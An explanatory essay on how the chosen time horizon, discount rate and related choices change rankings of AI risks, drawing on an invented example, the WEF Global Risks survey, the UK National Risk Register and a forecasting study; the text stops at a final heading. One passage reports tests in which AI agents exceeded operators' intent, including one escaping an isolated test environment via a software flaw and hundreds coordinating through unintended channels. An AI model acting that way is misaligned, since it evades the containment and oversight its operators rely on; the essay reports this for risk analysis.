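# How the chosen time horizon changes which AI risks look most important

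## What a time horizon is, and how it can reverse a ranking

In risk assessment, a time horizon is how far into the future an assessor looks. An insurer pricing a one-year policy looks twelve months ahead, while engineers designing a nuclear waste store look many thousands of years ahead. Anyone who ranks the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) must also choose a horizon, because the harms occur at very different times. Some are happening now, some would come only with much more capable systems, and some would be modest in any single year but might go on for centuries.

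Governments, companies and charities cannot work on every risk at once, so a ranking helps them decide where to spend. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries to judge 24 AI risks over the five years to September 2030. They chose five years because it was short enough for experts to rely on trends they could already observe, but long enough that AI capabilities might jump. The experts rated dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power and false information as the most severe risks. The study did not include a second ranking over fifty or five hundred years, so it cannot show how much the order depends on the five-year horizon.

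METR, which evaluates AI models, uses "time horizon" in a different sense. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the term means the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's work, that METR expects a model to complete with a given reliability.

### Three groups of risk

Near-term harms are damage from AI systems in use today, such as discrimination, fraud, disinformation and job loss. For example, criminals use AI to generate material for scams and blackmail. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review with more than 100 expert contributors, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider this use well documented, but they found little systematic data on how often it happens or how much damage it does. Near-term harms can still be large. Saeri and colleagues raised their threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100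 billion after a pilot test, partly because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims its developers and users did not intend. In extreme cases, humans lose control of the system, which might, for example, work around its overseers to keep pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes a broader definition from the international report, in which a misaligned system's goals conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly". This definition includes a system that faithfully serves a harmful developer, which the narrower one excludes. Misalignment is also distinct from loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that most writers on loss of control have in mind a takeover by capable, misaligned systems, and argues that people could also lose control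 through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control.

Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time. The standard example is a totalitarian government that nobody can remove. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts such a government in its gravest class, "existential" risks, alongside human extinction. The class below, "catastrophic" risks, covers disasters that hit enormous populations but allow eventual recovery. The classification depends heavily on duration, since a totalitarian government that fell after twenty years would drop out of the top class.

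Saeri and colleagues use a severity scale with a single top level for all kinds of harm, which puts "authoritarian lock-in" in the same level as a loss of more than 1 million lives or more than $100 billion. In a footnote, they wonder whether lock-in belongs closer to 100 million deaths. That seems hard to answer without specifying how long the regime lasts, and the scale gives no duration.

### Three invented harms

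The following example shows the effect of the horizon. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates of the size of any AI risk.

Suppose a planner has to rank three harms, all measured in the same unit, such as lives, money or some measure of welfare. Harm A represents near-term harms and does 1 unit of damage a year for 30 years. Harm B represents misalignment, with a 5% chance of a catastrophe in year 10 that does 1,000 units of damage to the people then alive. Harm C represents lock-in, with a 2% chance that a lasting regime begins in year 20 and does 5 units of damage a year.

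The planner multiplies each harm by its probability. B has an expected harm of 50 units, all of it in year 10. C has an expected harm of 0.1 units a year, starting after year 20 and continuing to the end of the planner's time horizon.

| How the planner counts | A | B | C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 years | 5 | 0 | 0 | A |
| First 30 years | 30 | 50 | 1 | B |
| First 1,000 years | 30 | 50 | 98 | C |
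| No cut-off, later costs marked down 3% a year | 19.6 | 37.2 | 1.85 | B |
| The same, with B's catastrophe in year 40 | 19.6 | 15.3 | 1.85 | A |
| First 1,000 years, adding B's cost to people who would have lived later | 30 | 545 | 98 | B |

In the top three rows, only the last year the planner counts changes, and each harm ranks first in one row. B overtakes A in year 10, when all of B's harm occurs at once. Lock-in (C) grows slowly, drawing level with A only in year 320 and with B only in year 520. A planner who looks 100 years ahead, which would be unusually far for a government, still assigns C just 8 units and ranks it last.

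### Five choices under one name

The lower rows of the table introduce other kinds of changes. People call nearly all of them a change of "time horizon", so it helps to have separate names for them.

A cut-off such as "the first 30 years" sets both an occurrence window and a consequence horizon. The occurrence window is the period within which a harmful event must begin in order to count. The consequence horizon is how long after the event the planner counts its effects. The distinction hardly matters for a harm like A, but it can greatly change C's score. If the window closes after 10 years, C scores zero even if its effects would last forever, because the regime begins too late. With a 30-year window, C scores 1 if the consequence horizon is 10 years and 98 if it is 980 years. Two planners can therefore both report a "30-year horizon" while one ranks lock-in at the top of the list and the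 other ranks it at the bottom.

The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a planner marks down later losses. At 3%, the planner divides a loss by 1.03 for every year of delay, so a unit lost in year 10 counts as 0.74 and a unit lost in year 100 as about 0.05. Every year still counts, but the effect on distant years is close to that of a time limit. In this version of the example, C's regime never ends, yet its discounted losses add up to 1.85 units, half of which come from the first 24 years. For C to overtake B with no time limit, the planner would have to lower the rate to about 0.2% a year.

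The totals also depend on whose interests count. The first five rows include only B's harm to people alive when the catastrophe happens, but a catastrophe that kills people also prevents later lives. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, count, and people who never come to exist lose nothing. A planner who rejects that view will want to include the loss of those later lives. Suppose that loss is 10 units a year for the 990 years after the catastrophe. Multiplied by the 5% chance of catastrophe, it adds 495 units and raises B's total from 50 to 545, more than five times C's.

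So a long horizon is not enough by itself to settle whether misalignment or lock-in ranks higher. Over 1,000 years, C ranks above B if the planner leaves out people who would have lived later, but including them reverses the order. A loss to those people of just under 1 unit a year would be enough to bring B level with C.

C's score depends on the same question, because most of its 98 units fall on people not yet born. If the planner counted only people alive today, and generously assumed that all of them would live another 80 years, C would score 6.

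These choices also interact. If a planner counts later generations but still discounts at 3%, B's 495 units from people who would have lived later shrink to about 12, so including those people adds little to B's total.

The arrival date is the year in which someone expects AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive work. It is a forecast, whereas the other four are decisions about what to count. In the example, it affects when the planner expects harm B, the catastrophe. If the expected date moves from year 10 to year 40, B's discounted cost falls from 37.2 to 15.3, below A's 19.6. The ranking reverses once the date reaches year 32. With a 30-year cut-off and no discounting, the same delay reduces B from 50 to zero.

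Forecasters disagree widely on that date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (10 November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Eleven days later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that real capabilities are far below those projected in forecasts of imminent superintelligence.

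Some people argue that AI risk is less urgent if it is far off. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions on AI risk down into chains of reasoning, has a heading for this argument. Only two speakers appear under it, so the study shows that some people argue this way but not how many.

A five-year window gives B a score of zero only because the example puts the catastrophe in year 10. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' five-year study did not think the worst risks were distant. They gave misalignment roughly a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody takes further precautions, and dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance.

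Those figures need some care because losses of $100 billion count as catastrophic in that study, and an AI system could cause them without anyone permanently losing control of it. The experts also rated only the risks they specialise in, and according to the study, specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. Even so, the result is a useful check on the example, because a short window removes a severe risk from the list only for people who expect it to come after the window ends.

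### Capabilities and impacts

Writers on AI often sort risks with simpler labels, "near-term" and "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) reviewed published uses of these labels and found that authors meant different things by them, sometimes within a single definition. One guide they quote defines near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced.

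Their remedy is to ask separately whether an issue concerns today's AI capabilities or much more advanced ones, and whether its impacts on society are immediate or distant. Biased software that rejects a job applicant this year involves present capabilities and an immediate impact. But present capabilities may also have distant impacts, and Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers neglect these because the usual labels don't cover them. They ask whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could lead to lasting inequality, and how applications that rely on large amounts of data will affect privacy norms in the long run.

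They also insist that both scales are matters of degree. There are many intermediate stages between today's systems and anything superhuman, each with its own problems. The state of a whole industry five or ten years from now, for instance, falls between this year and the distant future. When they placed research groups on a chart of the two scales, the AI Now Institute landed in the corner for current systems and immediate effects. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, worked mostly on long-term impacts but across the whole range of capabilities, which a label with only two values would have hidden.

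A 2016 exchange shows how this confusion can mislead a debate. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed such systems were close. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the real disagreement as being about how important and feasible it is to work on the problem now, which a survey about arrival dates could not settle.

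Their "impacts" scale combines when an effect begins with how long it lasts, although they list the two separately among the things that the old labels confuse. This matters little for most near-term harms, but it is a problem for lock-in. A regime could take hold within a few years and last for centuries, and a single position on the scale can't represent both.

Their point about present capabilities matters a good deal for the three invented harms, because A was assumed to stop after 30 years. If a tenth of it persisted, at 0.1 units a year for the remaining 970 years, A's total over 1,000 years would rise from 30 to 127. That is more than C's 98 and, if only people alive at the catastrophe count, more than B's 50. If all of A persisted, its total would be 1,000, which exceeds the larger figure for B too. A long horizon therefore favours the risks of advanced AI only if the harms of present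 AI fade. Whether they do is an empirical question, which Prunkl and Whittlestone raise without describing how today's harms would last for centuries.

They also found that the labels cover two considerations that have little to do with time. Certainty is whether a researcher prefers well-understood problems to speculative ones, and extremity is whether the researcher gives priority to the very largest harms. They suspect that the tension between these two is a central cause of the dispute between the research communities that work on present and on future AI. Moral views can also shape priorities independently of time. Someone who believes in helping the worst-off first will probably work on AI and global fairness whatever the horizon. Probability estimates matter too. A planner who puts the chance of harm B at 1% instead of 5% gives it 10 units instead of 50. If only people alive at the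 catastrophe count, that planner ranks A above B over 5, 30 and 1,000 years, and will still disagree with the first planner even if both adopt the same horizon.

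## The World Economic Forum survey: 30th over two years, fifth over ten

Every year, the World Economic Forum asks one group of people to assess the same risks over two periods, which shows directly how the time horizon changes the ranking. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than 1,300 people assessed 33 global risks. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the steepest climb of any risk on the list.

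### How the survey works

The Forum surveyed its network between 12 August and 22 September 2025. It received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302 after removing blank, rushed and duplicate ones. Of the respondents, 38% came from business, 24% from academia, 13% from civil society, and 10% each from governments and international organisations. More than half lived in Europe or North America. Unlike the AI specialists in Saeri and colleagues' study, they considered a list of risks ranging from inflation to earthquakes.

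The Forum defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". The AI entry covers any negative consequence of advances in AI, intended or not, for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. This includes both biased hiring programs and systems that nobody can control.

The survey uses two kinds of question for its three time frames. For 2026, respondents picked the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale". For the periods to 2028 and 2036, they estimated the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk on a scale from 1 to 7, and the Forum ranked the risks by their average scores. Severity means the effect on populations, the economy or environmental resources worldwide. Respondents gave no separate estimate of probability.

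The survey's phrase "over a 10-year period" might limit only when a risk occurs (an occurrence window), or also which damage counts (a consequence horizon). The second reading would leave out any damage after 2036. Geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of sanctions, tariffs and similar measures against rival countries, scored lower over ten years than over two. That would make no sense if respondents were adding up damage, because the longer period contains the shorter one, so at least some of them were probably picturing how bad the problem would be by 2036.

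### Which risks rise and fall

The change of horizon reorders most of the list. These are the positions of nine of the 33 risks:

| Risk | Most likely crisis in 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1st | 1st | 19th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| State-based armed conflict | 2nd | 5th | 12th |
| Cyber insecurity | 9th | 6th | 8th |
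| Economic downturn | 6th | 11th | 24th |
| Online harms | 32nd | 12th | 18th |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 13th | 24th | 3rd |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 21st | 26th | 2nd |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th | 30th | 5th |

Conflict and recession fall in the ranking as the horizon lengthens, while environmental damage and AI rise. AI climbs 25 places, and biodiversity loss, which has the largest increase in average score, climbs 24. Respondents therefore treated AI much as they treated slow environmental decline, as something that will be far worse in ten years than in two.

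Ranks can make small differences look large. Over ten years, AI averages 5.28 and geoeconomic confrontation 4.57, so the 14 places between them cover only 0.71 of a point. A slightly different group of respondents could easily have moved AI up or down a few places. AI's climb between the two horizons is harder to attribute to the choice of respondents, because its ten-year average is 1.78 points above its two-year average of 3.50. Even the two-year score is only half a point below the middle of the scale, so it hardly shows that respondents expected AI to do no harm before 2028.

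A risk can also fall in rank without being expected to ease. Respondents expect only geoeconomic confrontation to ease. Misinformation drops from second to fourth and cyber insecurity from sixth to eighth because environmental risks overtake both, and AI also overtakes cyber insecurity. Someone who used the two-year list to plan work on AI would put false information and cyberattacks far ahead of everything under the general AI heading. On the ten-year list, that heading comes directly after misinformation and ahead of cyber insecurity.

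### Why AI ranks eighth for 2026

In the one-year list, AI came eighth among the likely crises of 2026, ahead of cyber insecurity, but it came 30th over the two years that include 2026. This difference is much more likely to come from the question than from respondents expecting trouble from AI almost at once, then a lull until 2028, then something severe by 2036.

Only 4% of respondents, or about 50 people, chose AI as the likeliest crisis. Because each respondent had a single choice, AI's rank would be the same whether the other 96% considered it trivial or a close second. An average includes everyone's view. Suppose the 4% who chose AI also gave it the maximum score of 7 over two years. If the other 96% gave it about 3.35 on average, the overall score would be 3.50, which is what the survey found. A small, very worried minority can therefore produce both ranks without anyone changing their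 mind.

Reaching the top ten also took few votes. The risks in 11th to 17th place each had 2%, and AI had roughly two dozen more votes than each of them.

The two questions also cover different things, namely the likelihood of a crisis and the size of the impact. Online harms, such as child sexual abuse, harassment and bullying on the internet, show the opposite pattern to AI. They rank 12th for severity over two years but 32nd for 2026. Many people evidently consider them serious, but hardly anyone expects them to cause the next global crisis. The two groups of respondents also differed slightly, because only 1,105 people rated the severity of at least one risk. So only the comparison between two and ten years isolates the effect of the horizon.

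In a second survey in the same report, also covering two years, the World Economic Forum asked over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies which five risks posed the biggest threat to their own country. AI came first in three countries and among the top five in 20. For the G20 countries, Marsh McLennan's *Societal and technological threats rise on G20 business leaders' risk agendas* (2025) lists economic downturn and inflation as continuing near-term concerns. Those two risks rank only 11th and 21st over two years in the main survey. Rankings over the same two-year horizon can therefore be very different, depending on who answers and whether they are thinking about their own country or the world.

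### Distant harms or overlapping categories

The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for AI's low two-year rank. Respondents may see AI risks as "still relatively distant", or they may see them as part of more current risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. If the first explanation is right, respondents expect little harm from AI before 2028, but if the second is right, they may expect a great deal and have recorded it under other headings.

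The survey's list allows harms from AI to be counted under other headings. "Misinformation and disinformation" includes fabricated content, and therefore deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. The entry for unemployment expressly includes workers displaced by automation. The World Economic Forum's earlier article *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) counts false information, mass job loss, military use, cyberattacks and bias as harms from AI, and most of these have their own heading in the survey. The definitions do not specify whether an AI-written disinformation campaign belongs under AI or under misinformation and disinformation.

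The best evidence for overlap comes from the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, in which "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 29th of 34 risks over two years. Respondents could also pick up to five likely crises from a separate list of 20, which had no general AI entry but did include "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation". About 53% picked it, second only to extreme weather. These respondents were clearly worried about something AI was already doing, though some may have cared mainly about false information and little about who or what produced it. If the two-year list had been drawn up differently, AI might have ranked near the top without any change in respondents' beliefs.

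However, overlap between headings cannot easily explain the climb. The ten-year question has the same headings, with misinformation ranked fourth, cyber insecurity eighth and unemployment 14th. If respondents kept AI's two-year score down by counting its harms under other headings, they should have done the same at ten years, but the score rose by more than half. Perhaps they use specific headings for harms they can already see and the general AI heading for later harms they cannot yet describe. The simpler interpretation is that they expect AI to do more damage later.

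Answers to a separate question about the general outlook for technology support that interpretation. Of the respondents, 32% expected calm or stable conditions over two years, and only 18% over ten. But they may not think of the harms as distant, since a harm that has already begun and grows every year would produce the same scores as one that starts in 2030.

The report's chapter on AI covers both near-term and longer-term risks. It describes deepfakes as already flourishing, and cites an estimate that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years, a date between the survey's two-year and ten-year horizons. Another estimate in the chapter is that AI and related changes will add a net 78 million jobs worldwide by 2030. The chapter also discusses military AI systems that escalate a crisis in seconds, and a gradual loss of human control,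 which it calls the ultimate threat to societies.

The survey lists all of these as a single item, so the jump from 30th to fifth cannot show whether respondents were thinking about job loss, misalignment or both. This is the survey's most serious limitation for judging which AI risks gain importance at longer horizons.

### Three editions compared

The Forum has listed AI as a separate risk only since the 2024 edition, having previously grouped it with quantum computing, biotechnology and geoengineering. That edition ranked AI 29th over two years and sixth over ten. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) ranked it 31st and sixth, and warned against complacency. In the 2026 edition it rose one place on both lists, to 30th and fifth.

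Differences this small mean little because the number of respondents also changed, falling from 1,490 to 909 and then rising to 1,302. For the 2025 edition, the World Economic Forum merged, split and renamed several risks, and asked respondents to pick one risk from the full list instead of up to five crises. AI's eighth place for 2026 can therefore be compared with its rank in the 2025 edition, when it was outside the top ten, but not with its rank in the 2024 edition.

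AI's position changed little across the three surveys, although the two-year window ended in 2026 for the first and in 2028 for the third. If respondents had a fixed date in mind for serious AI harm, that date came two years closer with little effect on AI's two-year rank. They may expect the worst after 2028, in which case AI should start to climb the two-year list in later editions. Or they may place serious AI harm about a decade away whenever someone asks. Three surveys are too few to tell which explanation is right.

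Geoeconomic confrontation rose from 14th over two years in the 2024 edition to ninth in 2025 and first in 2026. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) describes this as a shift from a long-term concern to a short-term reality, after a year of upheaval in trade policy. The risk's ten-year rank fell from 16th to 19th between the 2024 and 2026 editions. Inflation's two-year rank has also been erratic, at seventh, 29th and 21st in the same three editions. The short-term list seems to follow the news closely, and a conspicuous AI accident or a wave of layoffs could presumably raise AI's rank in the same way.

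This is a reason to be careful about using the survey as a forecast. In autumn 2024, respondents ranked geoeconomic confrontation ninth for the period to 2027. Within a year, the next survey's respondents ranked it first for a largely overlapping period. Either the earlier group missed what was coming or the later group overreacted, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

The survey is much better evidence of what people with influence over budgets and laws worry about than of how harmful AI will be. It shows that their worries depend heavily on the period they are asked to consider. But unlike professional forecasters' estimates, a score of 5.28 can't be converted into a probability or a number of deaths, and the respondents may be wrong to expect AI to be more harmful in ten years.

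The Forum states its horizons and asks the same severity question for both, so readers can check how much the choice matters. It says that it uses several time frames to help decision-makers balance current crises against longer-term priorities, but it does not explain why the longer one is ten years. The UK government's risk register uses windows of two to five years, which fall between the Forum's two horizons. Neither the register nor the survey covers a long enough period to capture most of the damage from lock-in.

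## The UK National Risk Register: what a window of two to five years leaves out

The National Risk Register is the UK government's public list of emergencies the country should prepare for, drawn from a more detailed internal assessment. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026 and covers 95 risks and scenarios, including pandemics, floods and cyberattacks. Unlike the World Economic Forum's survey, the register uses probabilities, so readers can calculate how its short windows affect how likely a risk looks. For AI, the length of those windows matters less than the government's decision to classify AI as a long-running problem, because the register does not score such problems.

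### How officials score a risk

Officials begin with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. For a pandemic, they assume that up to half the population falls ill. They then score the scenario's impact and likelihood, each from 1 to 5, and plot the two scores on a grid.

The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, disruption to essential services and economic damage. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition, officials consider the scope, scale and duration of each harm, mainly within the UK. Longer-lasting effects therefore count for more, but the method doesn't specify how far into the future to count them. The highest score is also 5, so a three-year pandemic and a permanent dictatorship could receive the same score.

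The likelihood score depends on the chance that the scenario happens at least once within five years for non-malicious risks, such as accidents and floods, or within two years for malicious ones, such as terrorism. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) says the window is shorter for malicious risks because they can change much more quickly. A chance below 0.2% scores 1, 0.2–1% scores 2, 1–5% scores 3, 5–25% scores 4, and anything higher scores 5.

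Suppose an event has a constant hazard rate of 2%, meaning a 2% chance of happening in any year if it has not happened yet. The chance that it happens within two years is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, which scores 3. Within five years the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, which scores 4. An accident, assessed over five years, can therefore outscore an attack, assessed over two, that is just as likely in any given year. To score 4, an accident needs a hazard rate of about 1% a year, and an attack needs about 2.5%.

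This distortion is modest. Moving from two years to five multiplies a small probability by about 2.5, and the top of each middle band is five times the bottom, so the change never adds more than one point.

The windows have a much larger effect on a hazard that starts late. If the event cannot happen in the first five years but has a 2% chance each year after that, it gets the lowest score under both windows. Its chance of happening within 20 years is 26%, which would get the highest score.

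### Acute and chronic risks

The register scores only acute risks, which are distinct events that may need an emergency response, such as a wildfire or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are continuous problems that gradually damage the economy, security or way of life. The government gives climate change, antimicrobial resistance and AI as examples, and responds to them with policy instead of emergency services. The Cabinet Office says chronic risks generally develop over a longer period, "but not always", so the distinction depends at least as much on the kind of response as on time.

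The 2020 register included chronic risks. The government dropped them from its internal assessment in 2022 and from the public register in 2023, while it worked on a separate way of assessing them. The 2023 edition still had a short passage on AI, which mentioned false information and a possible loss of economic competitiveness.

The UK Government published the replacement, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in July 2025. It sets out 26 risks in seven themes and assigns no probabilities, because officials consider the usual probabilistic methods "less effective" for systemic, enduring problems. They reviewed evidence, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. They also suggest an exercise in which organisations follow a scenario from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond.

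Much of the AI entry concerns near-term harms, including biased decisions, convincing disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and the automation of jobs, which could reduce tax revenue. A diagram also includes the risk that criminals or states could use advanced AI to design biological weapons.

The entry then describes short-term trajectories and longer-term uncertainties, without giving dates for either. In the short term, AI-enabled disinformation could reduce trust in government and the media, and freely available models could help less skilled attackers. The longer-term uncertainties are how many jobs AI displaces or creates, and whether countries enter an AI arms race that makes it harder to agree on controlling misuse.

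The entry does not mention loss of control. It comes closest when it says that advances in AI could outpace safety measures. It also does not mention lock-in, although a separate entry on dominant technology companies says they could weaken governments by threatening to relocate.

So a longer horizon did not bring misalignment into the government's published analysis. Officials writing about medium- and long-term risks mostly described present harms growing larger. In the invented example, a longer horizon brought misalignment into the analysis only because the planner had already listed it.

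### Where loss of control went

On 20 February 2026, a written question in Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In his answer of 25 February, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the Cabinet Office minister neither promised to include them nor ruled it out. He said that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had a separate AI risk register that did include loss-of-control scenarios. He gave no time horizon or scores for them.

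The science department's role in this has probably changed since. The House of Commons science committee addressed its September 2026 letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, to the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

The July edition of the National Risk Register changed its treatment of AI only slightly. The government added seven risks, including cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) links these additions to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. The guide to the new edition keeps the two windows and still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk. It requires the officials responsible for each acute risk to show how AI and other chronic risks might make it worse.

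AI can therefore raise the score of a cyberattack without being scored itself. The guide's list of the most significant risks has no separate entry for AI, and the guide does not mention loss of control.

The five-year window does not seem to explain this. Saeri and colleagues also looked five years ahead, and found that experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk without further precautions. The experts' 17% estimate for misalignment would score 4 for likelihood on the register's scale, the same as a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. It would still score 4 over two years, at about 7%, if the risk were spread evenly over the five years.

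The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the experts could have been thinking of many smaller losses around the world that add up to a catastrophe, whereas the register covers particular scenarios and mostly damage to the UK. But misalignment would get the lowest likelihood score only if the 17% were more than 80 times too high. Unless officials are far more sceptical than the experts, the classification of AI as chronic explains the missing score better than the window does.

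That classification fits some forms of loss of control better than others. It fits a chronic problem, such as people gradually handing over decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back, better than an emergency in which an AI system escapes from a company's computers and attacks a hospital network. It is less clear which window officials should use for such an attack. For malicious risks, they weigh an attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability, but a misaligned system might pursue a harmful aim and have the capability to attack without any person intending the result.

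Within two months of the July edition, the government was describing sudden incidents. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September about tests in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had gone beyond what their operators intended. One agent exploited an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels nobody meant them to use.

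Narayan, the AI minister, stressed that all the incidents happened in testing or development, and that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. The incidents are evidence that AI systems can get past weak controls, but not that a national emergency is close. He said the government had nonetheless committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

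The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, went further by naming loss of control. Ministers would consider strengthening a cybersecurity bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight, and would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that on 30 November the prime minister called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. By autumn the government was preparing for a sudden AI emergency, although its July guide had placed AI among the gradual problems.

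Deliberate attacks using AI fit the register much more easily. In November, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). The register's window for malicious risks is also two years, and it already has entries for cyberattacks.

### Arguments about short windows

The Cabinet Office describes the register as a planning tool, not a prediction. Emergency planners need a scenario specific enough to work out how many generators a hospital needs, or how to supply water to a town whose pipes have failed. A scenario about an AI system in 2045 would give them little to rehearse. There is also little agreement on how likely it is. The House of Lords Library describes the routes by which people might lose control of AI as theoretical, and both the likelihood and the impact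 as uncertain.

The government deliberately prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, so some of its work would help in an AI incident that the register does not list. A hospital without electricity needs a generator whether a storm, a hostile state or an AI system caused the power cut. Planners may therefore not need a separate AI scenario. But the Cabinet Office weakened this argument in its October announcement, when it warned that a major incident involving AI agents could happen faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and would require new expertise.

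Another defence of the short window is that officials can add a risk when it gets closer. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* was the first edition to draw on an internal assessment that officials update more regularly, and the next edition followed 18 months later. This approach works well for risks that come with enough warning and take less than five years to prepare for. It works less well for AI if researchers need a decade to learn how to control advanced systems, or if capabilities suddenly improve between editions.

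In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that government officials had relied too heavily on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic, and had paid too little attention to long-term risks. It recommended that they consider a wider range of scenarios and assess long-term risks alongside short-term ones, including how the two interact.

The Chronic Risks Analysis partly meets that recommendation, since it describes long-term risks and their connections to emergencies. But it has no common scale, so an official dividing a budget cannot use it to compare AI with flooding. The government could score the same risks over a second, longer period, as the World Economic Forum does in the survey that ranks AI fifth over ten years. The probabilities would be rough, and officials might reasonably worry that a precise-looking score would hide how little they know. They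 could publish wide ranges instead, just as the register already shows uncertainty around its scores.

The government has assessed AI risks over both longer and shorter horizons before. *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, which it published in October 2023, covered systems that produce text, images and other content. The paper concluded that, over this short period, such systems were more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. It forecast that digital harms such as cyberattacks and fraud would be the most likely and have the greatest impact.

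In the same month, the Government Office for Science published *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which used scenarios set in 2030. It found too little evidence to rule out that highly capable systems could threaten human existence if they were misaligned or poorly controlled, though it noted that many experts thought this very unlikely. The papers also covered different systems, so the extra five years may not explain the whole difference in their findings. A five-year window starting with the 2023 register would have ended before 2030, but one starting in July 2026 runs until July 2031.

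## Forecasters who disagree about 2100 and nearly agree about the next thousand years

A register that looked further ahead would need probabilities for events many decades away, and people who have thought hard about AI give very different estimates. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were much less worried. After eight weeks, the median worried participant put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. But when the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median was 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

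The worried group's figure was about 170 times the sceptics' on the question about 2100, but only 1.3 times on the question about the next thousand years. The longer horizon may not explain the whole change, because the two questions also covered different outcomes. The institute published enough detail to estimate how much the horizon and the outcomes each contributed.

### How the study worked

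The project grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups of participants: experts on the relevant dangers, and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions over short periods. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Participants had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

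Some readers suspected that the two groups had not engaged properly with each other's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up designed partly to test this, an "adversarial collaboration" in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a paper on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

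The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected each of them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. During April and May 2023, participants made forecasts, argued on an online forum and held fortnightly video calls with someone from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

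Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A collapse had to begin before 2100, so the occurrence window was 77 years, but the consequence horizon was at least a million years. This definition excludes most kinds of lock-in; for example, a permanent dictatorship over eight billion people would not count unless it also ruined the economy.

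### Separating the horizon from the outcomes

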